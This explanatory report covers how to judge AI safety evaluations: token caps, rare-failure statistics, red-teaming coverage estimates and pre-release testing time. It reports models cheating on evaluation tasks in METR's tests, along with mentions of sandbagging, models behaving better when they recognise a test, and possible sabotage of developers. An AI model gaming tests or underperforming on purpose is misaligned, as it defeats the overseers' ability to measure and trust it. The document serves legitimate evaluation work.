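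A low count is therefore good evidence that raising the cap alone would achieve little, but raising it may not help even when the count is high. One of the two unnamed models that Seah and colleagues tested hit the cap on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, yet doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved its success rate. The model often got stuck in loops, making exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs. Seah and colleagues conclude that the token limit did not cause the failures. That is probably right for this model, but they doubled the limit only once, and AISI later found that newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

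In the power electronics study, one model limited to 115,000 output tokens succeeded in 1 of 48 runs on tasks that involved building a simulation, because it used up its budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs. Evaluators can identify such cases by setting a much higher limit and rerunning some of the attempts that reached the original one, or by reading the logs to see whether the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

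### Where is success cheapest?

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts are independent, this equals the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success.

AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Under a very low cap, nearly every attempt fails, so the few successes are expensive. A higher cap lets more attempts reach a solution. As the cap rises further, most of the attempts still running have gone wrong or face a problem the model cannot solve, so extra tokens mainly add cost. AISI suggests that evaluators look for this dip in cost per success to estimate capability without overspending.

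But the budget at the dip may be far too small to show what the model can do. In the invented example below, an evaluator makes 100 attempts at $0.20 per million tokens. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap.

| Cap (million tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $39 | $9.80 |
| 5 | 20 | $92 | $4.60 |
| 10 | 32 | $166 | $5.19 |
| 20 | 40 | $294 | $7.35 |
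| 50 | 48 | $630 | $13.13 |
| 100 | 50 | $1,140 | $22.80 |
| 200 | 50 | $2,140 | $42.80 |

The cost per success is lowest with a cap of 5 million tokens, but an evaluator who chose that cap would report a 20% success rate for a model that can reach 50%. Raising the cap from 20 million to 50 million tokens adds eight successes for $336, or $42 each. A company automating routine work might not want to pay that much, but an attacker whose target is worth thousands of dollars would.

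Averages over many tasks can also be misleading. An attacker could get the same results from several attempts with 5 million tokens each, as the table might suggest, if every task has some chance of success at that budget. But if all 20 successes come from the same easy tasks, repeating short attempts will never solve the hard ones.

### What could an attacker or user afford?

An evaluator can also start from what someone could realistically spend on a task. For an attacker, the relevant amount is total spending on one target, so an evaluation can match an attacker's tokens per attempt and still fall far short of the attacker's effort. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 each on average, so a tester who makes five attempts at a task spends about $50. An attacker with $10,000 and a single target could make about 1,000 such attempts, 200 times as many as the tester, and needs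 only one to work.

An evaluator can also compare the compute budget with the cost of human labour. METR describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which a model still does at least as well as a person given the same budget. Below that amount, anyone who could hire a person has a reason to pay for the model instead. An expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The highest price AISI reported for an attempt with 50 million tokens was just under $60, so the same money would buy more than 30 attempts. Someone attempting such an attack would have no economic reason to stop after one or two.

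These budgets go out of date as prices fall. AISI notes that capabilities too expensive to use today may become affordable as tokens get cheaper. An evaluation that must support a decision for two years should allow for what an attacker's money will buy at the end of that period. A small budget can still suit other purposes, such as comparing models over time, for which AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap.

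### Minimum informative budgets and forecasts

In July 2026, AISI announced work on "minimum informative budgets". A budget would qualify once extra compute no longer increases the model's reach, which is the share of tasks it can solve at all. McFadyen and colleagues count a task only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reach is more useful than the average success rate for judging a claim about what a model cannot do, because the average can keep rising just because the model solves tasks already within its reach more consistently.

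AISI also said it was developing ways to forecast performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. As of late November 2026, its blog listed no later post on either method. The nearest follow-up is optstop, a free tool that reduces the number of repeated runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that, as results come in, the tool calculates a range that probably contains the true success rate, and stops testing once that range is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. When success is below 1%, it treats the range as five times wider than it is, so testing continues longer. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned runs each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs while changing scores by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these trials used exam-style questions and writing tasks, not long tasks with tools.

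Optstop changes how many times a model attempts a task, but not how long each attempt can last. If an evaluator capped The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, no attempt would finish, and Optstop would produce a very precise but misleading estimate close to zero, which more attempts at that cap would not correct. However, the money Optstop saves can pay for longer runs.

The simplest way to forecast high-budget results is to extend the line from the slope test, as AISI suggested in March. The forecast will be too high if the curve flattens later. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it covers. The forecast can also be too low. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a line fitted to completions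 below that budget would be flat, and extending it would give a forecast that no model ever finishes. Counting completed steps instead reduces this problem.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) proposes a method for predicting an upper limit on the tokens or time a model will need for each new task. The method can learn from runs that were cut short, and it guarantees how often the predicted limits will hold overall. But if a run is cut short before reaching its predicted limit, there may be no way to tell whether that prediction was right.

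Any forecast needs checking against some long runs. An evaluator who has runs of 50 million tokens can fit a line to the first 10 million, predict the rest and compare the prediction with the actual results. If the prediction is wrong at 50 million, there is little reason to trust the same method at 500 million.

### Why a plateau does not prove a ceiling

If the slope is zero and almost no runs reached the cap, more tokens would probably not have helped that model in that set-up, though a different scaffold might have. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that a stronger scaffold raised the same model's task completion rate from 2.8% to 8.3% and its partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. The model also wrote 3.6 times as many tokens per task, so the improvement came from the scaffold and extra compute together. Relying on a plateau is still risky, because a new scaffold may let a model use tokens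 it would previously have wasted.

Changing how a run uses its tokens can have a similar effect. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a study of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, in which a single long session at first improved faster than a series of fresh attempts but later fell behind. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) cites a method that periodically starts new branches from the best run so far. With the same compute, this method beat both a single run and the best of several separate runs.

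Training can also create a plateau. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models with reinforcement learning. This method has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers usually cap the length of these practice answers to save money. An answer that reaches the cap without a solution earns no reward, even if the reasoning was on the right track.

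In all 18 main training runs on mathematics, the trained models scored higher than the originals near the training cap but lower at larger budgets. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, scored 34.8 percentage points above the original model when both had 4,000 tokens and 30.2 points below it when both had 64,000. Results on 60 competition problems from one run with a cap of about 8,000 tokens show how complete the plateau can be.

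| Tokens allowed | Original model | Trained with an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A slope test on the trained model would show a perfect plateau from 16,000 tokens onwards. The test would correctly show that more tokens do not help this model, but it would not reveal that the model scored 78.8% before the training.

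Prompting the model to continue did not restore the lost performance. Zavidnyi and colleagues took the version trained with a 4,000-token cap, removed its final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. With 64,000 tokens allowed, this added nothing in mathematics and only 3 to 5 points in science and coding. They think the training had compressed the model's reasoning as well as teaching it to stop early. The plateau may therefore be a real limit for people who can only use the finished model. Someone with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could train it further, but the study did not test whether that would restore the lost ability.

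The cause seems to be training on answers that were cut short, rather than on short answers in general. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the model on its own short answers that had ended naturally, it scored 4.3 points above the original at 64,000 tokens. When they cut longer answers off at about 4,000 tokens, made the model conclude, and trained it on the results, it scored 38.4 points below the original. The damage was smaller outside mathematics, where the version with the 4,000-token cap lost about 9 points in science and coding.

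This is strong evidence that the effect exists in small models (those tested had 4 to 5 billion active parameters), but it is unknown whether it exists in the largest commercial models. If it does, it would help explain Tillman's observation that some models improve with more compute only up to the most they used per task in training. Outside evaluators would struggle to check this, because they would need to know the developer's training caps or have access to an earlier version of the model.

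### The price of a whole evaluation

A larger cap may look cheap for a single run, but evaluators have to pay for it many times over. The compute for an evaluation costs

tasks × repeats × cost per run × model versions

Running each of AISI's 71 tasks five times costs about $3,550 at the average price of $10 per run, but that covers only one version of a model. A developer may want to test an early version, the final version, one without safeguards and a later update. Testing all four would cost about $14,200, or $85,200 if every run cost $60, which is just above the highest price AISI reported. Skipping versions is risky, since AISI got stronger cyber results from a newer version of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first.

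These figures are only a rough guide for other evaluations. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on easier tasks and nearly $100 on a few hard ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. It also reports that testing one leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. In another comparison it describes, costs for identical tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups, largely because of the scaffold. METR says the full cost should include any experiments the model runs, such as training a small model.

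An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between longer runs and more runs. Doubling the cap at most doubles the cost, because runs that finish under the old cap cost no more, so halving the number of repeats would cover it. For AISI's hypothetical model, this would add about 5 points to the measured success rate but make the random error up to 40% larger. That is usually worthwhile when many runs are ending at the cap, but not when the curve is flat. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring compute costs are already squeezing the people who evaluate leading models, so many of them will face this choice.

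### What an evaluation report needs to disclose

Readers can apply most of these checks themselves if the evaluator publishes the right information.

| Information | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| All limits on tokens, turns, time and money | Find out which limit stopped the runs |
| Success rates at several budgets | Calculate the slope at the cap |
| The reason each run ended | Separate censored runs from failures |
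| Total cost and number of successes | Calculate cost per success and compare spending with an attacker's |
| Number of tasks, repeats and model versions | Judge how precise the results are and what a larger test would cost |
| Scaffold, feedback and rules for resubmitting answers | Judge whether another set-up might move a plateau |

The evaluator also has to say whether the token count includes what the model reads or only what it writes. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software projects, models read 36.3 billion tokens and wrote only 192.7 million, because the software resent the earlier conversation at every step. A cap of 10 million tokens is therefore far tighter if it includes what the model reads. AISI's caps cover both, while Jiang and colleagues, Zavidnyi and colleagues and the power electronics study count only output.

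Even when defined the same way, a token cap can restrict some scaffolds much more than others. In *SWE-Marathon*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt with one scaffold and 4.8 million with another. A cap of 2 million would not have affected most attempts with the first scaffold but would have stopped most attempts with the second.

AISI wrote in March 2026 that some organisations disclose their limits but that the practice is not consistent. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends that evaluators record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. But it does not cover tests in which models use tools to work through long tasks, where the size of the token budget often matters most.

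## How much searching is enough when a test finds nothing?

A larger token budget lets a model work longer on each attempt. But the number of attempts often matters more when testers are looking for something a model does rarely, such as giving a harmful answer. Even if 300 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be high enough to cause harm.

### What a clean test rules out

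Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

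If a test finds no failures in 300 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1% (the rule of three). If the true rate were 1%, about one in 20 such tests would still find no failures.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,800 | 0.11% | 1,070 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

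The second row matches a published result. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. They warn that "zero is not a rate", and the result is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 930 runs.

Three million clean runs may be affordable for short chat answers. AISI's long cyber runs cost $10 each on average, so three million of them would cost $30 million. Even after that many clean runs, a model with the highest failure rate consistent with the result would fail about once a day, with a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day.

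### Dependent and unrepresentative trials

Testers often reach a large number of runs by repeating a smaller number of prompts. If 300 runs consist of 30 prompts with ten attempts at each, the ten attempts tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation for the number of independent runs they are worth is

300 / [1 + (10 − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same prompt. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 5.5%. If all ten attempts at a prompt always give the same result, the runs are worth only 30 and the limit is 10%.

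Repeating a prompt reveals failures that a single attempt misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most likely token at each step, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

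Grading errors could account for some of that increase. If the software judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the questions. But another model, Olmo-3-7B, had a flagged answer on only 18% of questions after the same number of attempts. Unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers, most of the 74% is probably real.

The wording of a question also matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one question, Phi-4's chance was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. A tester could collect 10,000 harmless answers to the original question and calculate an upper limit of 0.03%,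 when the chance for a user who chose the worst wording would be more than 600 times higher.

Running the same test more times cannot correct this. It also cannot help if the model recognises the test and behaves better in it. A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously. Under the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a failure. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates without waiting for failures to occur.

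*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each test query, the probability *p* that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then takes the ten riskiest queries, converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plots the score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that are at least as risky. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points should often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of *p* for the riskiest query among, say, 90,000.

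Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of misuse forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The average error was about 50-fold, so some errors must have been very large, although many of the probabilities were tiny.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would write one particular sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. All these forecasts assume that real users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which isn't true of attackers who change their approach when it fails.

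Another approach is to make failures common, measure them, and correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately less safe version of the model and sample answers from it. They weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the less safe model)

If the less safe model writes a particular failing answer once in 100 attempts and the original would write it once in 100,000, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 runs of the original model with no failures would only put the rate below 0.6%.

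Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, and keep reversing the changes until failures are frequent. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 runs then failed. They use those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes as they undo the training, and extrapolate back to the finished model's failure rate.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the value found by direct counting. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. Each batch needed about 1,000 graded runs, plus some ungraded ones, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. Importance sampling was more accurate when failures took only one form, but much less accurate when the altered model rarely produced the same kinds of failure as the finished one. In one case, its estimate was nearly 80 times too low.

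That weakness matters for safety testing because the most worrying failure may be one that nobody expected. The evidence also comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters writing short pieces of code. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, and Angell and colleagues' method also needs its weights, so outside testers can use them on a commercial model only if the developer cooperates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered and repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in failure, but it too needs access to the model's internal workings.

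### How large must a comparison be?

In an uplift study, researchers ask one group of people to do a task with an AI model and another group to do it without one, then compare how many succeed. If the groups do about equally well, either the model gave little help or the study was too small to detect the help it gave.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

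*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a rise from 30% to 40%, the calculation is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The study therefore needs about 350 people per group, or 700 in total. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

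| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,372 |
| 5% | 10% | 431 |

With only 50 people per group, researchers would have an 18% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40%. If 30% succeeded in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −18 to +18 percentage points. A result of "no significant uplift" would then not rule out AI raising the success rate from 30% to 48%.

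The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study that did find an effect. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If this is a 95% interval and each person contributed one result, each group had at least 130 people.

That is well below 350, but the effect was large. If 30% of the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 67% in the AI group, and about 25 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. A study with 130 per group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, so it is too small to rule out a modest effect.

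Comparisons between AI set-ups can be much smaller. The power electronics study mentioned earlier had only 16 runs in one group and 24 in the other. It would have needed about 120 runs in each group to have 80% power to detect a difference as large as the one it observed (75% against 58%).

Comparing rates of rare failures is even harder. In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, 2,000 runs of a model before safety training and 2,000 afterwards typically produced no failures, so testers could not tell whether the training had helped. Testers would need about 470,000 runs of each version to detect a fall from one failure in 10,000 runs to one in 20,000.

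For decisions about dangerous capabilities, the upper end of the range is more useful than statistical significance. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Adding safeguards is the right response to such an inconclusive result, whether the tests were too small or the models really were becoming more helpful.

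### Have the testers found most of the flaws?

People who attack a model's safeguards cannot simply count one known type of failure. They also need to know how likely they are to find something new if they continue. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is

(number of flaws seen exactly once) / (number of trials)

This works because each trial can be treated as if it were the latest one. It would have revealed something new only if it found a flaw that no other trial found. The share of trials that did so is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that one more trial will reveal something new.

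Suppose testers try 500 randomly generated prompts, and each prompt exposes at most one flaw. One flaw appears 12 times, others appear 6, 3 and 2 times, and four appear once each. The chance that the next prompt exposes a new flaw is about 4/500, or 0.8%, so the testers can expect to find one in about 125 more prompts.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many flaws remain. It squares the number of flaws seen once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice, which here gives 4² / (2 × 1) = 8. The testers have found eight flaws and should expect at least eight more. The estimate is rough because they found so few, and a second flaw seen twice would have halved it.

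Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, a form of automated software testing in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week without causing a crash. Böhme counted the different paths that the inputs took through the code, rather than the crashes.

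| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The time since the last discovery made new paths seem easier for the fuzzer to find at the second reading, when they had actually become about nine times rarer. A red team that reports finding nothing new for two days is relying on the same poor indicator.

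*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the Good–Turing figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes an error, if none has so far. The limit is loose because most new paths are harmless. If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have put the crash rate after 24 hours below 2.4 in 100 million, about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing limit. Good–Turing is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the tool has yet to explore. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning systems by estimating how often they will face conditions that are rare in their data or missing from it.

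### Do the assumptions hold for people and models hunting for flaws?

Good–Turing assumes that each trial is a random draw from the same set of possibilities. Modern fuzzers break this assumption by building on inputs that revealed something new, which makes later discoveries more likely. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates of the remaining risk were then far too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

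*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested possible corrections on eight programs. One existing method still gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. Two others, including the paper's own, usually gave estimates that were too high, on average by a factor of more than 30. An overestimate is safer, but it can keep testers working long after they could have stopped.

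Expert red-teamers depart even further from random sampling because they read the model's answers, develop promising ideas and share them with colleagues. If a team keeps reusing an attack that works, it records the same flaw repeatedly and few flaws appear only once, so the estimate is too low. The estimate may be too high if the team moves on as soon as it finds each flaw, because nearly every flaw then appears once. Developers may also fix flaws during the test, which changes what remains to be found.

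The result also depends on what counts as a separate flaw. If the testers in the 500-prompt example decided that the four flaws seen once were versions of a single weakness, no flaw would have appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding something new would fall from 0.8% to zero.

An AI model that generates attacks can come closer to meeting the assumptions. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance, generating every query independently from the same instruction. Good–Turing would suit such a search, but it would estimate only what the same model would find with the same instruction. A model that adjusts its attacks after earlier ones fail has the same problem as a modern fuzzer.

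For human testers, it may be better to treat each team as one trial. Each team can then learn as it goes, as long as the teams do not share their findings. Suppose five teams work separately and find 12 flaws between them, nine of which were each found by just one team. A sixth team of similar skill should then find about 9/5, or 1.8, new flaws. Five teams are too few for a precise estimate, but so little overlap would be a strong sign that the search is incomplete.

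### Hours of expert testing

Testers can also report how many expert hours it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find an attack that worked across a range of requests related to biological misuse, using two models released six months apart. It took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The time needed to find one attack depends partly on luck. If an expert had the same constant chance of success per hour against both models, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about 1 of 41 comparisons. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but one search of each model isn't enough to measure how much stronger the safeguards had become. The attacks also suggest a real improvement, since a publicly known weakness was enough for the first model while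 the second required a new attack.

The time it takes to break a model's safeguards against one kind of misuse doesn't reliably predict the time it takes for another. AISI found that the same model could take much longer to break for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, and that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent models. In every system it tested, it found attacks that worked across a range of harmful requests. A report of "40 hours of red-teaming" therefore needs to state which safeguards the experts attacked, what access they had, and whether they succeeded.

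If testers find no successful attack, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how often attacks could succeed. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour, 100 hours without a successful attack are compatible with an average of one success every 33 hours. To support the claim that an attack would take an expert at least 300 hours on average, testers would need about 900 hours without success. That is more than five months of full-time work for one person, or about three weeks for eight people, though eight people who all try the same ideas will do much less than 900 hours' worth of distinct searching.

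## Did the evaluators have enough time?

External evaluators, meaning organisations independent of the developer, often have only a few days or weeks with a model before its release. They can buy more tokens, but they can't extend this period themselves because the developer decides when access starts and when the model is released.

### What to count

The most informative figure is the number of working days between the evaluators' first usable access to the final model and the company's decision to release it. Published timings often run from first access to any version of the model until launch day, which makes the time available look longer than it was.

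METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. METR first received an early checkpoint (a version saved during development) and three days later a second one. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

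| Counting from | Weekdays up to and including the preliminary report |
|---|---|
| First access to any version (4 November) | 9 |
| Access to the version later declared final (7 November) | 6 |
| Warning that tests should be repeated (12 November) | 3 |

METR describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks. But everything in its report dates from after the bug warning, except for results it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. METR published the report on 19 November, so the main tests took a week at most.

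The log also shows smaller delays. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November, including whether the company knew of techniques that would greatly improve the model's performance. It received the most critical answers on 10 November. Evaluators can do other work while they wait, so they do not lose the full three weekdays, but they may have to redo tests if an answer changes their plans.

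Readers also need to know whether the evaluators tested the version the company released. If the evaluators tested a different version, they can rerun a sample of tasks on the released one and see whether the results match. This takes much less time than a second full evaluation, though a small sample could miss a change in rare behaviour.

Finally, the results have to arrive early enough to affect the decision. If evaluators find a serious flaw, the developer needs time to fix it and the evaluators need time to test the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which the last step was missing. The testing evidently came early enough to prompt a change. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix, but AISI was unable to run the tests that would have verified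 the final configuration.

Launch day is also too late a deadline for some risks. A model that could speed up AI research or sabotage its developer's work may do so as soon as staff start using it. In its forecast of future OpenAI models, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI might have used similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. In that case, a four-week test ending on launch day would have started about a month after the risk did. For such risks, the report should also give the date of first internal use.

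### Days of access and hours of work

Evaluators may not use all the time available, so the length of the evaluation window doesn't measure how much they worked. When METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025, no developer was involved, so no company set a deadline. METR still spent only about one working day per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It warned that a different scaffold might have produced much better performance.

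The amount of work evaluators can do in a given access period depends on the size of the team. In ten working days, two people can put in 20 person-days, while ten people can put in 100. The larger team will not necessarily learn five times as much, because some work has to happen in sequence. Evaluators can't interpret a failed run until it finishes, or test a fix until someone has written it.

Automation has a similar limit. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days: 8 to run the tests and 12 to design them, fix faults and read the results. Software that runs the tests ten times faster would cut the total to 12.8 days. To finish in 5 days, the team would also have to speed up the human work or skip some of it.

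In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 instead of all 385 and judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. But METR searched the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance in only 81 transcripts, and said it hoped to cover all its main runs in future.

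More time with the same tests does not always resolve uncertainty either. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Spending another week closing the loopholes might have helped, but running the same tasks for longer would probably have produced more cheating.

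Evaluators should therefore report person-days alongside calendar days, and separate the time spent running tests from the time spent building and interpreting them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, evaluators had days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

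The testers complained partly about what a short test would miss. Windows Central reports that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work, so a one-week test might well have missed them. Later models do not necessarily need two months of testing, since testers now have better tools and more experience.

The critics also said that OpenAI was skipping some of its most demanding tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had committed to training special versions of its models to see how far someone could adapt them for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. It had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. Outsource Accelerator quotes a former technical employee who criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that differed from the models it released, calling this "bad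 practice".

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that no agreed standard required the special training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The comparison between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not say how long each of them had access. The six months may cover the whole testing programme, while the few days refer to individual testers' access. At least one evaluator also had longer than a few days. METR reported spending three weeks on OpenAI's o3, which came out less than a week after the Financial Times article, and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI reported 15 days, which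 matches METR's figure if those were working days.

A long testing programme can still end in a rush. Outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. But Windows Central relays a report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run its tests, and quotes a source who said "We basically failed at the process."

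Automation could explain part of the reduction, as METR's quick repeat of its tests suggests, but not why OpenAI would stop training special versions of its models for misuse tests, if it did. To show that its testing had become faster without becoming less thorough, OpenAI would have to publish the hours of work that went into testing each release and list which earlier tests it had automated, kept or dropped.

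### How long evaluators had in 2025 and 2026

Developers publish their test results in system cards, some of which state how long outside groups had for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these statements and evaluators' own up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some dates may be wrong. The table combines some of these entries with the METR and AISI cases described above. Apollo Research is a safety laboratory that tests models for deception, among other things.

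| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Tests of the released version; METR had an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Tests of the released version; AISI had an early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | A comparison of scaffolds on identical tasks, partly because of infrastructure problems |
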